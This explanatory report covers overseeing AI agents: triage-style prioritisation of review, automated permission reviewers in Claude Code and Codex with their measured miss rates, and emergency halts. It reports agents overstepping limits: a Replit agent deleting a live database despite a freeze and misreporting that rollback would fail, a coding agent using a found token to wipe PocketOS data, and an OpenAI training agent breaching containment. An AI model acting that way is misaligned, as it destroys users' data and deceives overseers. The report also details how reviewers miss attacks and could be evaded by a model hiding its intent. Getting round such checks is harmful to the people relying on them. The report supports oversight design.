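|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 14 | 6 | 22 |
| Yellow | 0 | 9 | 59 | 68 |
| Green | 0 | 3 | 55 | 58 |
| Total | 2 | 26 | 120 | 148 |

Responders chose the right tag for 66 patients (45%). They ranked 79 too high and three too low, and none of those three needed major treatment. Patients with red tags reached hospital after a median of 1.3 hours, about an hour before the others. Both people in immediate danger had red tags, but two cases are too few to estimate how often responders identify such patients. Both died, one on arrival and the other about six weeks later.

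Some of the overtriage came from how responders applied START. Seven patients with yellow or red tags had been walking at the scene, so they should have been tagged green. Responders also seem to have treated patients strapped to backboards as unable to walk.

Crews do much better in exercises. *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time* reports that crews correctly tagged 83.6% of 1,090 simulated casualties. But applying the rules to a scripted casualty is easier than matching what a hospital later finds.

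The largest study of the Emergency Severity Index shows how a low error rate can mislead. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments in Northern California from 2016 to 2020, comparing the triage level assigned by nurses with the treatment each patient later received. Nurses undertriaged 3.3% of visits and overtriaged 28.9%.

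These figures are shares of all visits, so they do not show that the nurses met the trauma targets. Among patients who turned out to need critical treatment, nurses had put only 65.9% at level 1 or 2. They had ranked the other third too low, which hardly affected the overall rate because such patients are rare. An overseer's record can mislead in the same way. If 1% of requests are harmful, an overseer who approves everything is right 99% of the time.

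Information the hospital already had could have prevented some of these mistakes. Patients taking insulin or similar diabetes drugs were 30% more likely to be undertriaged than other patients, and many undertriaged patients later needed concentrated glucose. Sax and colleagues suggest automatically flagging patients who take these drugs. Their study covers an older version of the index, and the 2023 edition puts more emphasis on abnormal vital signs.

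### Sorting with AI

AI can help nurses identify more of the sickest patients. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Taylor and colleagues of a tool that advises triage nurses. According to the software vendor iatroX, the study covered 174,648 visits at three sites. The share of critical-care patients that nurses identified rose from 78.8% to 83.1%, and the median wait to reach a care area fell from 12 minutes to 8. Other changes at the hospitals may explain part of the improvement, and nurses using the tool still missed about one critical patient in six.

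Catching more sick patients usually means more false alarms. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, 2026) reviewed 27 studies and modelled how AI might affect triage in 10,000 emergency visits. The model projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical cases and 45 to 120 more false alarms, or roughly three or four extra false alarms for each additional case caught. These projections depend on assumed error rates, so they don't show that patients would do better.

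A model can also sort only the clear cases. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested 16 models that give a probability for each level of urgency. With a 5% error margin, the best could use a few early answers to decide, for about half of users, whether the user had an emergency. The other half would have to answer more questions.

But the wording of a record can distort the order. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, describes an experiment that paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. Adding one stigmatizing detail to a record led AI models to move some of the high-risk patients down the queue. Agents' descriptions of their own requests could distort a queue in the same way, so a team should sort by facts that a separate program can check.

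### When false alarms hurt the patients who need help most

Overtriage does little harm only when there are enough beds and staff. If a hospital has two free operating theatres and ten patients with red tags, eight must wait, and the tags don't show which eight can safely do so. Lerner and colleagues note that most methods don't rank patients within a colour. One exception gives each patient a numerical score and accounts for available resources, but it takes about 45 seconds per patient instead of 30.

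Lerner and colleagues also cite a review of mass casualty incidents that found an almost linear relation between overtriage and poor outcomes. *Management of mass casualty incidents* links overtriage to deaths among the critically injured, and explains that overtriaged patients use up resources that others need more. The most chaotic incidents may produce both more overtriage and more deaths, so the link doesn't prove that overtriage caused the deaths. After the train crash, 13 hospitals shared the patients, and Kahn and colleagues did not find that overtriage had harmed anyone.

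The 35% limit is a poor guide for a disaster because Newgard and colleagues' guideline covers everyday ambulance work and explicitly excludes mass casualty events.

The Emergency Nurses Association warns that when a department is full, colleagues sometimes press triage nurses to give patients a less urgent level. It wants the level to reflect the patient's risk, regardless of how many beds are free. If nurses lower it because of crowding, staff can't tell from the levels how many high-risk patients are waiting.

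### Sorting again while patients wait

A fast first sort is safer if someone repeats it. Suppose a responder returns to the woman with the injured leg after fifteen minutes, finds her taking 34 breaths a minute, and gives her a red tag. The first tag was correct under the rules, but it described only her condition when it was assigned. Lerner and colleagues recommend changing priorities as patients' conditions, available resources and scene safety change.

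Repeating the sort is difficult. In a New York disaster drill with 130 actors playing patients, ambulance crews tagged 78% of them correctly overall. When a patient's condition changed during the drill, crews updated the tag correctly only 62% of the time.

In emergency departments, a nurse can change a patient's triage level until a doctor or other clinician has seen the patient. The nurse records what changed, why the level is now different and what they did about it.

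### Two hundred requests and time for twenty

Suppose agents send an overseer 200 requests an hour, and the overseer can examine 20 of them at three minutes each. The comparison below uses these assumptions:

- Ten of the 200 are serious requests, meaning that they could do major harm that nobody could cheaply undo. The other 190 are reversible or could do little harm.
- In both groups, 1% of requests are harmful. A harmful serious request costs 5,000 if it runs, and any other harmful request costs 100.
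- The overseer catches 90% of the harmful requests they examine and passes 95% of the harmless ones. Each false block costs 100.
- Requests arrive in random order, and any that the overseer doesn't examine within the hour will run.

Over 100 hours, agents send 1,000 serious requests, ten of them harmful, and 19,000 others, of which 190 are harmful.

| Average over 100 hours | First come, first served | Serious requests first |
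|---|---|---|
| Serious requests examined | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmful serious requests stopped | 0.9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Other harmful requests stopped | 17.1 of 190 | 9 of 190 |
| Loss prevented | 6,210 | 45,900 |
| Cost of false blocks | 9,900 | 9,900 |

The overseer stops 18 harmful requests either way, so counting only catches would show no difference. Sorting the requests prevents more than seven times as much loss as taking them in order of arrival, because the overseer catches the requests that would do the most harm. Taking them in order of arrival is worse than having no overseer, since the false blocks cause more loss than the catches prevent.

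Because of false blocks, examining the other requests just to fill the hour also lowers the net saving. If the overseer examined only the serious ones, the net saving would rise from 36,000 to about 40,000. The overseer could also spend up to six minutes on each, which might raise the catch rate.

### Too many urgent requests

The comparison assumes that whoever sorts the requests marks every serious one as urgent and nothing else. Real sorting is less accurate. In the next table, the overseer examines the requests marked urgent in random order and turns to the others only if time is left.

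| Serious requests marked urgent | Other requests marked urgent | Urgent requests per hour | Harmful serious requests stopped, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 10 | 9.0 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 8.6 |
| 80% | 5% | 17.5 | 7.2 |
| 95% | 35% | 76 | 2.3 |
| 100% | 100% | 200 | 0.9 |

Sorting at the trauma limits of 5% undertriage and 35% overtriage would mark 76 requests an hour as urgent. The overseer would reach only about a quarter of them and stop 2.3 of the ten harmful serious requests. With a stricter sort that missed four times as many serious requests, the overseer would stop three times as many harmful ones, because they could examine every request marked urgent. The available review time allows the team to mark only about 5.5% of non-serious requests as urgent.

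This may be hard for a team to accept. After each accident, someone is likely to suggest adding another kind of request to the urgent list, and each addition looks prudent by itself. Eventually the list includes every kind of request, and the overseer is back to handling them in the order they arrive.

When there are too many urgent requests to examine fully, a quick second sort can help. The overseer could spend ten seconds on each of the 76 urgent requests, asking only whether someone could undo it. That would take about 13 minutes and leave time for 15 full examinations. If the second sort kept 80% of the serious requests and no more than 15 requests in total, the overseer would stop about 6.8 of the ten harmful ones. The 80% is an assumption, though people may be better at judging whether an action can be undone than at spotting harmful commands. A program could also make this judgment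 for many requests.

The default for requests that nobody examines also matters. By the threshold formula, letting an unexamined serious request run loses less than blocking it only if the possible harm is below about 9,900. If the harm could be larger, the system should block urgent requests that nobody reaches. This default stops some harmless work but keeps damage from getting through. With 76 urgent requests an hour, the system would block 56 unexamined ones, about 55 of them harmless, for a loss of around 5,500 an hour.

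A request can also become more serious while it waits. Suppose an agent asks at 2 p.m. to delete a folder of product photos, and a program ranks the request low because a backup exists. At 2:30 the backup fails its test. The program should then move the request to the front of the queue, and it can do so only if it keeps checking the facts behind each ranking.

Finally, the team needs to find out which serious requests its sorting misses. The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022) requires trauma centres to tell ambulance services how accurate the services' triage was. An overseer could check the sorting by examining two randomly chosen requests an hour from those not marked urgent. But if the sorting marks 95% of serious requests and 5% of the others as urgent, this would find only one missed serious request about every 180 hours. The team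 would learn faster by also checking how it had ranked the request behind each known accident.

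## Automated reviewers that pass hard cases to people

An overseer who can examine 20 requests an hour could keep up with 200 if something else reliably settled the other 180. Two widely used coding agents now attempt this, Claude Code with a setting called auto mode and OpenAI's Codex with a similar one called Auto-review. In both, an automated reviewer leaves the user only a few of the agent's actions to deal with.

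### How the two systems decide

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the manual for Claude Code, auto mode takes each proposed action through four steps:

1. Fixed rules written by the user or their company allow the action, block it or ask the user.
2. If no rule applies, actions that only read, and most edits to files in the project's folder, go ahead without review.
3. The reviewer judges nearly everything else, such as other commands and network requests.
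4. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue.

The reviewer works in up to two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the answer is no, the reviewer assesses the action again, reasoning step by step before it answers. It weighs the damage the action could do against the evidence that the user asked for it.

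The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the commands' results. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't argue the reviewer into approving, and leaves out the results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. The reviewer also did worse at catching overreach when the engineers included both.

Codex relies more on a sandbox, which limits the files the agent can change and whether it can reach the internet. The agent works inside the sandbox without review, and a second model judges its requests to act outside it. OpenAI (2026) explains that this model can approve low-risk actions, and also high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough. OpenAI's manual page *Auto-review* adds that the model receives the results of earlier commands, which Claude Code's reviewer does not. After a denial,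 the agent must find a materially safer approach or stop and ask the user.

Neither system checks whether an authorised action is correct. Suppose the shop's owner had told the agent to delete all orders more than seven years old. A reviewer could see that the deletion was risky but that the owner had asked for it, so it would probably approve. The date column might record something other than when each order was placed, and the reviewer couldn't learn that from the owner's message or the command.

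### Blocks that the user can lift, and blocks that hold

Auto mode has soft and hard blocks. A soft block covers a destructive action that the user may want, and the user can lift it by asking for exactly that action. In an example from Anthropic, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorise it to overwrite a project's shared history, but naming that operation does. A hard block applies whatever the user asks for. The built-in one covers sending private data to outsiders, and companies can add their own.

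Terraform's destroy command, which deleted Alexey Grigorev's course platform, is among the actions that auto mode now blocks by default. But this is a soft block, which the user can override, and Grigorev thought the command was logical, so he might well have told the agent to go ahead. A hard block on destroying live infrastructure would have been more likely to prevent the deletion.

Even a hard block depends on a model recognising the action, so for anything that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a fixed rule that the program applies before the reviewer is involved. Instructions given in conversation are the least dependable. The reviewer enforces a user's instruction to wait for review before releasing anything, but that instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space.

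### From 720 requests to three

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect on people's attention with figures from OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the automated reviewer, which approves 713 and denies seven. The agent finds a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stops to ask the user after the other three.

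Without the reviewer, the user would have to answer all 720 requests. This would take 6.6 hours at 33 seconds each, the time people took when given a summary of consequences. A user who gets only three requests could spend ten minutes on each and still save about six hours. Most of the 10,000 actions need no decision from anyone because of the sandbox, so OpenAI advises teams with too many routine reviews to adjust the sandbox's limits before they loosen the reviewer.

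Both systems also interrupt the agent after repeated blocks. In Claude Code, auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. In an unattended session, the blocked action stays blocked and the agent carries on with other work. Claude Code also blocks an action if the reviewer fails to return a verdict. Codex ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews.

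Chance alone would rarely cause these pauses. In Anthropic's tests the reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, and at that rate an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach twenty blocks. A pause therefore usually has a lasting cause. The agent may keep attempting something dangerous, or the reviewer may lack information, such as the fact that a storage site belongs to the company. According to Anthropic's manual, missing information is the usual cause.

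Under these rules, the user sees the cases that the reviewer keeps blocking, but not the ones it wrongly approves. If an agent makes three separate dangerous attempts and the reviewer has a 17% chance of missing each, there is a 43% chance that at least one will get through before three blocks in a row can alert anyone.

### What a tired user can still answer

A person can read three requests more carefully than 720, but by then that person has grown used to the agent working alone. If people like the testers in Anthropic's experiment had the final say on every block, the share of dangerous commands stopped would fall from 89% to 13%.

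The testers didn't know that a reviewer had objected, and a warning might have made them more careful. But if most warnings come from missing facts, users will probably learn to click through those too. Neither company's published tests measure how well users judge the cases that reach them.

Even a tired user knows better than the reviewer what they meant to allow. When Anthropic examined the reviewer's mistakes, it found that the reviewer had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user had asked the agent to tidy a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated that as permission to overwrite shared history. Asking the user "Did you also want to delete Alice's branches?" is therefore more likely to get a useful answer than showing them a command and an approve button.

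When the answer depends on something the user doesn't know, such as what the shop's date column records, the system should keep the action blocked and pass the question to someone who does know.

Codex limits the damage a careless answer can do. A user can override a denial for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer then examines the action again, taking the override into account, and can still refuse. Similar actions later need their own approval.

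### What the companies tested

Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. Either an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which a reviewer may also find harder to spot.

The second stage of review causes many of these misses. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. Adding the second stage cut the false blocks to 0.4%.

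If one action in 1,000 is harmful, adding the second stage reduces the expected loss only when a false approval is less than about 780 times as bad as a false block. For the shop's irreversible deletion, a false approval is 1,000 times as bad, so the cautious first stage would do better alone. But the first stage alone would reach twenty blocks after about 235 harmless actions, and the user would soon be answering prompts again.

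Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer by adding synthetic attacks to records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the reviewer, and Apollo retested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. The improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on unseen attacks suggests the improvement was general, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the reviewer also wrongly blocked more actions.

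Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test how well agents resist instructions hidden in what they read. No attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but this is only weak evidence that the reviewer works, because just 0.09% succeeded against Claude with permission checks switched off. Against an OpenAI model in Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so Auto-review prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

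In OpenAI's own tests, Auto-review stopped 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach, including unwanted data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. It stopped 99.3% of synthetic attacks that used planted instructions to steal data or run hostile code. When the test also included deletions and tampering with data, it stopped 90.2%, though Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the misses too minor to block.

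Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. Users approve almost everything, so some of the 0.9% it denied may have been harmful.

### Ambiguous requests

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 tasks, to test auto mode on requests with unclear limits. For example, a user might ask an agent to cancel "the stale jobs" for a range of tickets when the system also holds very similar jobs that belong to other people. For each task, the researchers defined exactly which jobs, files or services the agent was allowed to change.

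The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 were outside those limits. Of those 142, 115 (81%) went ahead, partly because auto mode doesn't review edits to project files, which made up 93 of the 253 changes. Among the 160 changes it did review, auto mode missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

The reviewer blocked about 30% of the actions it should have blocked and 32% of those it should have allowed, so on these tasks its verdict gave almost no information about whether an action was authorised. It blocked more often when the system was important, but this also stopped many more authorised actions.

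In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to versions released by November 2026. Claude Code's reviewer missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%) and Codex's missed 78 of 84 (93%). The reviewer in Qwen Code, a similar agent from Alibaba, missed 28 of 35 (80%). None of the three reviewers was significantly more likely to block an out-of-scope action than an authorised one.

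The drop from 70% to 54% doesn't show that Claude Code's reviewer improved. When Yang and colleagues had it judge the same 24 actions again, it missed 10 in one run and 16 in another. The newer test also used a different agent, which proposed different actions.

Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't reliably help either. Codex missed 82 of its 84 actions instead of 77, and Qwen Code missed 26 of 35 instead of 25. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage and the system counts a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, Claude Code's false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

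*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem on a larger scale. A small model that had to answer in a structured format gave no usable decision in about 120 of 160 cases. Each failure blocked the operation, so the model looked strict even though it had decided few of the cases. A team should count failed reviews separately from real denials.

### Why the results are so far apart

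The companies mostly tested actions that look dangerous, such as leaking data or overwriting history. In AmPermBench, a forbidden action can differ from an allowed one only in whose job or file it affects. Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict Anthropic's, because the two tests used such different work.

The reviewers also lacked the rules the researchers used to grade them. Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke limits that did not appear in the user's request or any earlier command result. If a user asks an agent to delete old test files and never says "only mine", a reviewer can't know that other people's files are off limits.

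That only partly excuses the reviewers. Anthropic instructs them to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By that standard, they should have blocked far more of these actions, or at least asked the user to clarify.

If all seven denials in OpenAI's illustration were correct, a reviewer that catches 90.3% of harmful requests would have missed fewer than one, while a reviewer that catches only 7%, as Codex's did on the ambiguous tasks, would have missed about 90. Ordinary work probably contains fewer ambiguous requests than AmPermBench, but we can't tell from the number of denials alone how many harmful actions got through.

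### Writing down what the agent may touch

Authorisation scope is the set of things a user has allowed an agent to act on. Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request to state this scope, for example that the agent could delete only test files that belonged to Alex and to the login system. The reviewers then judged the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Blocked, scope stated |
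|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, whereas making a reviewer stricter usually reduces one kind and increases the other. The agents also behaved better when they repeated all 128 tasks with the scope stated. None of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action, and the share of tasks that ended exactly as they should rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

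These are best-case results, because Yang and colleagues wrote the sentences from the answer key. A real user may forget a limit or state it wrongly, and the study did not test incomplete or mistaken statements. Naming the target directly in the request is simpler and may achieve much of the benefit. When requests did this, Claude Code and Codex never proposed an out-of-scope action, and Qwen Code did so for only 3% of requests.

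*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) reports a similar benefit from clearer company rules. Beno tested 23 models on synthetic agent actions. When he added examples and counterexamples to show where each rule applied, all 23 caught more violations and 21 raised fewer false alarms. Beno works for a company that sells approval tools, but his result fits the others. In Jing and colleagues' study, where each case set out the relevant permissions, two of the eight reviewers judged all 160 cases correctly.

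A clear rule still fails if the reviewer can't tell what the action affects. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the name of the job's owner appears in the result of an earlier command. In tests with a common reviewing procedure, models that were told the scope still missed 60% of job cancellations outside it. When they could also see earlier results, they missed 4%.

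Yet Anthropic hides those results from its reviewer to protect it from planted instructions. A separate program could look up the one fact that the reviewer needs. Claude Code already checks for unsaved work before commands that could discard it, and passes the result to the reviewer. The shop could similarly look up the dates of the newest orders that a deletion would remove and pass them to the reviewer.

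The reviewer must also act on what it finds. When the scope was stated, Codex's reviewer rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorisation and medium for risk but approved 16 of them, mostly because the harm seemed small or reversible. Approving such an action may be reasonable if it affects only a scratch file, but not if it affects a colleague's running job. A team that wants its limits enforced should have the system block or escalate every action the reviewer rates as unauthorised, whatever its risk.

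A second reviewer is another option, but it can be expensive. On 1,215 access requests in Jing and colleagues' study, a second reviewer caught the first's only wrong approval but also refused 171 legitimate requests that the first had allowed. With the shop's figures, that would prevent a loss of 100,000 at a cost of 17,100. If each harmful action cost only 1,000, the second reviewer would cost more than it saved.

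### Changes that still need a person

Both companies warn against relying on these systems alone. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have refused, and they don't expect such a system ever to provide guarantees. They also say it doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox. Anthropic advises people to use auto mode when they trust the general direction of a task, and to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

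Users can build that advice into the system with a fixed rule that requires a person's approval before certain commands run, even in auto mode. A rule that covers too many commands brings back the hundreds of prompts that the reviewer was meant to replace. The shop could limit the rule to deletions and large changes in the live database. The prompt should show how many records the command affects and what the owner originally asked for.

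## Halting and undoing actions that outrun their supervisors

Automated reviewers let some harmful actions through, and an agent can repeat such an action many times before anyone works out what is wrong. Stock-trading firms had this problem before AI agents existed, because their programs place thousands of orders a minute. In 2012, Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes of faulty trading.

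### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock trading, reconstructed the accident in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July 2012, the firm installed new code for this program a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight.

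The missed server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and didn't retest the old function. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. When orders arrived with that switch set, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept trading after the orders were filled.

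Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30 on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails gave staff a chance to find the fault before it lost any money, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began, senior staff saw large holdings building up in an account for trades that the system couldn't match to an order. The account mixed trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the holdings came from. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

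Engineers looked for the fault while the program continued to trade. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. Reverting to the previous version is a common remedy when new software malfunctions, but here the previous version contained the fault, so more orders set off Power Peg. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, the engineers made things worse by acting on a wrong diagnosis. Disconnecting the program from the market would have stopped the trading whatever the cause, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do that.

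By the time the trading stopped, 212 customer orders had produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

### Stopping before anyone knows the cause

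An overseer who suspects a fault can halt the system first or diagnose it first. Let p be the probability that the fault is real, r the loss per minute if it is, t the minutes needed for a diagnosis, and B the cost of a needless halt. Diagnosing first costs prt on average, and halting first costs (1 − p)B. Halting first is cheaper when

t > (1 − p)B / (pr)

Knight's loss averaged about $10 million a minute. Suppose its staff had put the chance of a serious fault at 10%, and a needless halt would have cost $1 million in lost business. They should then have disconnected the program unless they could find out within 54 seconds whether it was faulty. At a 50% chance, they would have had six seconds. This calculation assumes that halting does no damage of its own, which is often true of trading but not of every task.

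An automatic limit can halt trading within six seconds, which is too little time for people to make such a decision reliably. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unmatched trades were building up, but nothing stopped the trading when the account passed it. The unwanted holdings grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit would have stopped the trading almost immediately. It might also have stopped trading on ordinary days, because the account held other trades too.

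A limit also has to measure the right thing. Knight limited the price of its orders but not how many the program could send, and the price limit didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as the 212 orders had. The SEC faulted the firm for not comparing the orders leaving the program with those entering it. An overseer could apply the same comparison to an agent that handles refunds. If three customers have asked for refunds and the agent has issued 300, a program can stop the agent before anyone finds the cause.

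### Trading halts and cancelled trades

Stock exchanges have controls that stop everyone from trading at once. In the United States today, all share trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. It pauses again at 13%, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Such a halt would probably not have stopped Knight, because it was buying about as much as it was selling and moved individual stocks more than the whole market.

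A trading halt gives people time to find out whether there is a good reason for a fall in prices. It could also make the fall worse, because traders who see a halt coming may sell early while they still can. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China's experience suggests that the magnet effect can be serious. In January 2016, its exchanges introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and a halt for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On two of the first four trading days, prices fell 5%, trading paused, and prices reached the 7% limit within minutes of reopening. The regulator suspended the system that week and acknowledged that it had produced a magnet effect.

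American evidence is more favourable. During a sudden crash on 6 May 2010, an automatic five-second pause interrupted trading in a major futures contract, and its price began to recover when trading resumed. The halt for a 7% fall took effect on four days in March 2020, and the fall never reached 13%. A review by exchanges and trading firms concluded that these halts had calmed the market. However, the exchanges were judging their own rules, and the index still ended two of those days down about 9.5% and 12%.

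Neither country's experience shows what prices would have done without a halt, because halts happen only on days when prices are already falling sharply. The levels that trigger a halt may also explain some of the difference. In China, only two percentage points separated the pause from the full stop, so traders had good reason to hurry once the market reopened.

People who use an agent may rush to act before an expected halt, much as traders may rush to sell shares before a market halt. A team that knows its agents will freeze at 6:00 might hurry approvals through at 5:45.

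Exchanges can also cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, meaning those made at prices far from the market's. The test is how far the price has moved, so exchanges don't need to know what caused the error. After Knight's accident, they cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by 30% or more. Knight had made most of its trades at believable prices, and the people on the other side might already have resold the shares or made other plans. Cancelling all the trades would have moved some of Knight's loss onto them.

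### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a company whose tools build software from a user's description. Fortune (2025) reports that the project was under a freeze meant to prevent any change to live systems, but the agent ran commands without permission and deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

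The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work, but he was able to recover the data. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory guide already said rollbacks reverse database changes. Lemkin told Fortune he should have challenged the agent's answer. An overseer who has just watched an agent make a serious mistake should use a source other than that agent to find out how to recover from it.

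The PocketOS deletion in April 2026 involved a different agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a test environment when it found an access token that also worked on live systems. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so one command deleted both. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the most recent other backup was three months old. The agent had been given safety rules, and when Crane asked it to explain, it listed the ones it had broken.

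| | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop the deletion | Seconds | Nine seconds |
| Request for approval | None | None |
| What failed | A freeze that the agent could ignore | Written safety rules, and limits on what the token could do |
| The customer's means of recovery | A rollback, which the agent wrongly said would not work | A backup three months old |
| How the data came back | The customer restored it | The hosting company restored it from its own snapshot |

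PocketOS had no reason to expect that snapshot. Eleven days earlier, another customer of its host, Railway, had asked for help after a similar deletion. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

No overseer could have stepped in quickly enough in either case. Both agents also had instructions that should have prevented the deletion, but these worked only if the agent followed them. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones. This is a better safeguard than a freeze because an agent working on the test database has no access to the live one, whatever it does. Replit also improved its rollback system and began work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not make changes.

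### Thirty-five seconds to stop a model

OpenAI has tried to shorten the time between deciding to stop an agent and stopping it. In November 2026, the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it contains its models from training to release. One measure is a central system that tracks every job running a model on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt.

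OpenAI's system for halting models in development acts on the computers that run them, so it can stop a job even if the researcher's own program has no stop function, according to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because these computers store each job's permission to run for a short time before checking it again. OpenAI is working to reduce this delay to zero. If the control system itself fails, model output stops too. Halting by default suits research, where a needless stop mostly wastes time.

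OpenAI has not said how fast its agents act, so the next table assumes one action every five seconds. The right-hand column uses the size of a team OpenAI assembled to work on a famous mathematical problem.

| Time | Actions by one agent | Actions by 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 7 | 70,000 |
| 30 minutes | 360 | 3.6 million |
| 2 hours 48 minutes | about 2,000 | about 20 million |

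Seven actions may be tolerable if each changes one file, but at PocketOS a single action deleted everything. A halt that takes 35 seconds would have come too late there, even if someone had ordered it the moment the deletion began. It would do more good in a case like Knight's, where losses built up over 45 minutes at an average of about $6 million every 35 seconds.

The longer times in the table show that making a decision can take far longer than carrying it out. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its containment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that a monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later. The job stopped two and a half hours after that. The final step took 35 seconds, so eliminating it would hardly have changed the total.

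Overseers can decide faster if they have a default. The Next Web (2026) had reported earlier that month that OpenAI's staff pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This rule is sensible because staff who are still unsure halt the activity instead of investigating further while it runs. The September job evidently ran much longer than 30 minutes after the alert, and the published account doesn't explain why. OpenAI now also stops a job automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

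Stopping a model's output doesn't stop the commands it has already sent. If an agent tells a server to delete a million records and is halted a second later, the server will keep deleting. An overseer also needs a way to stop those commands, such as cutting the agent's connections to the database and cancelling any queries still running.

### When stopping halfway does harm

Knight kept losing money after it stopped trading, because it still had to sell billions of dollars of shares at whatever price it could get. Halting was still right, since more trading would only have added to the problem. In other tasks, leaving the work half done is more dangerous than either never starting or finishing it.

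Suppose an agent is moving a hospital's patient monitors from a failing server to a new one. It disconnects the monitors from the old server, then connects them to the new one. If an overseer sees an alarming message and halts the agent between these steps, the nurses lose their readings. Letting the agent finish could be safer, even if the overseer later decides the move was a mistake.

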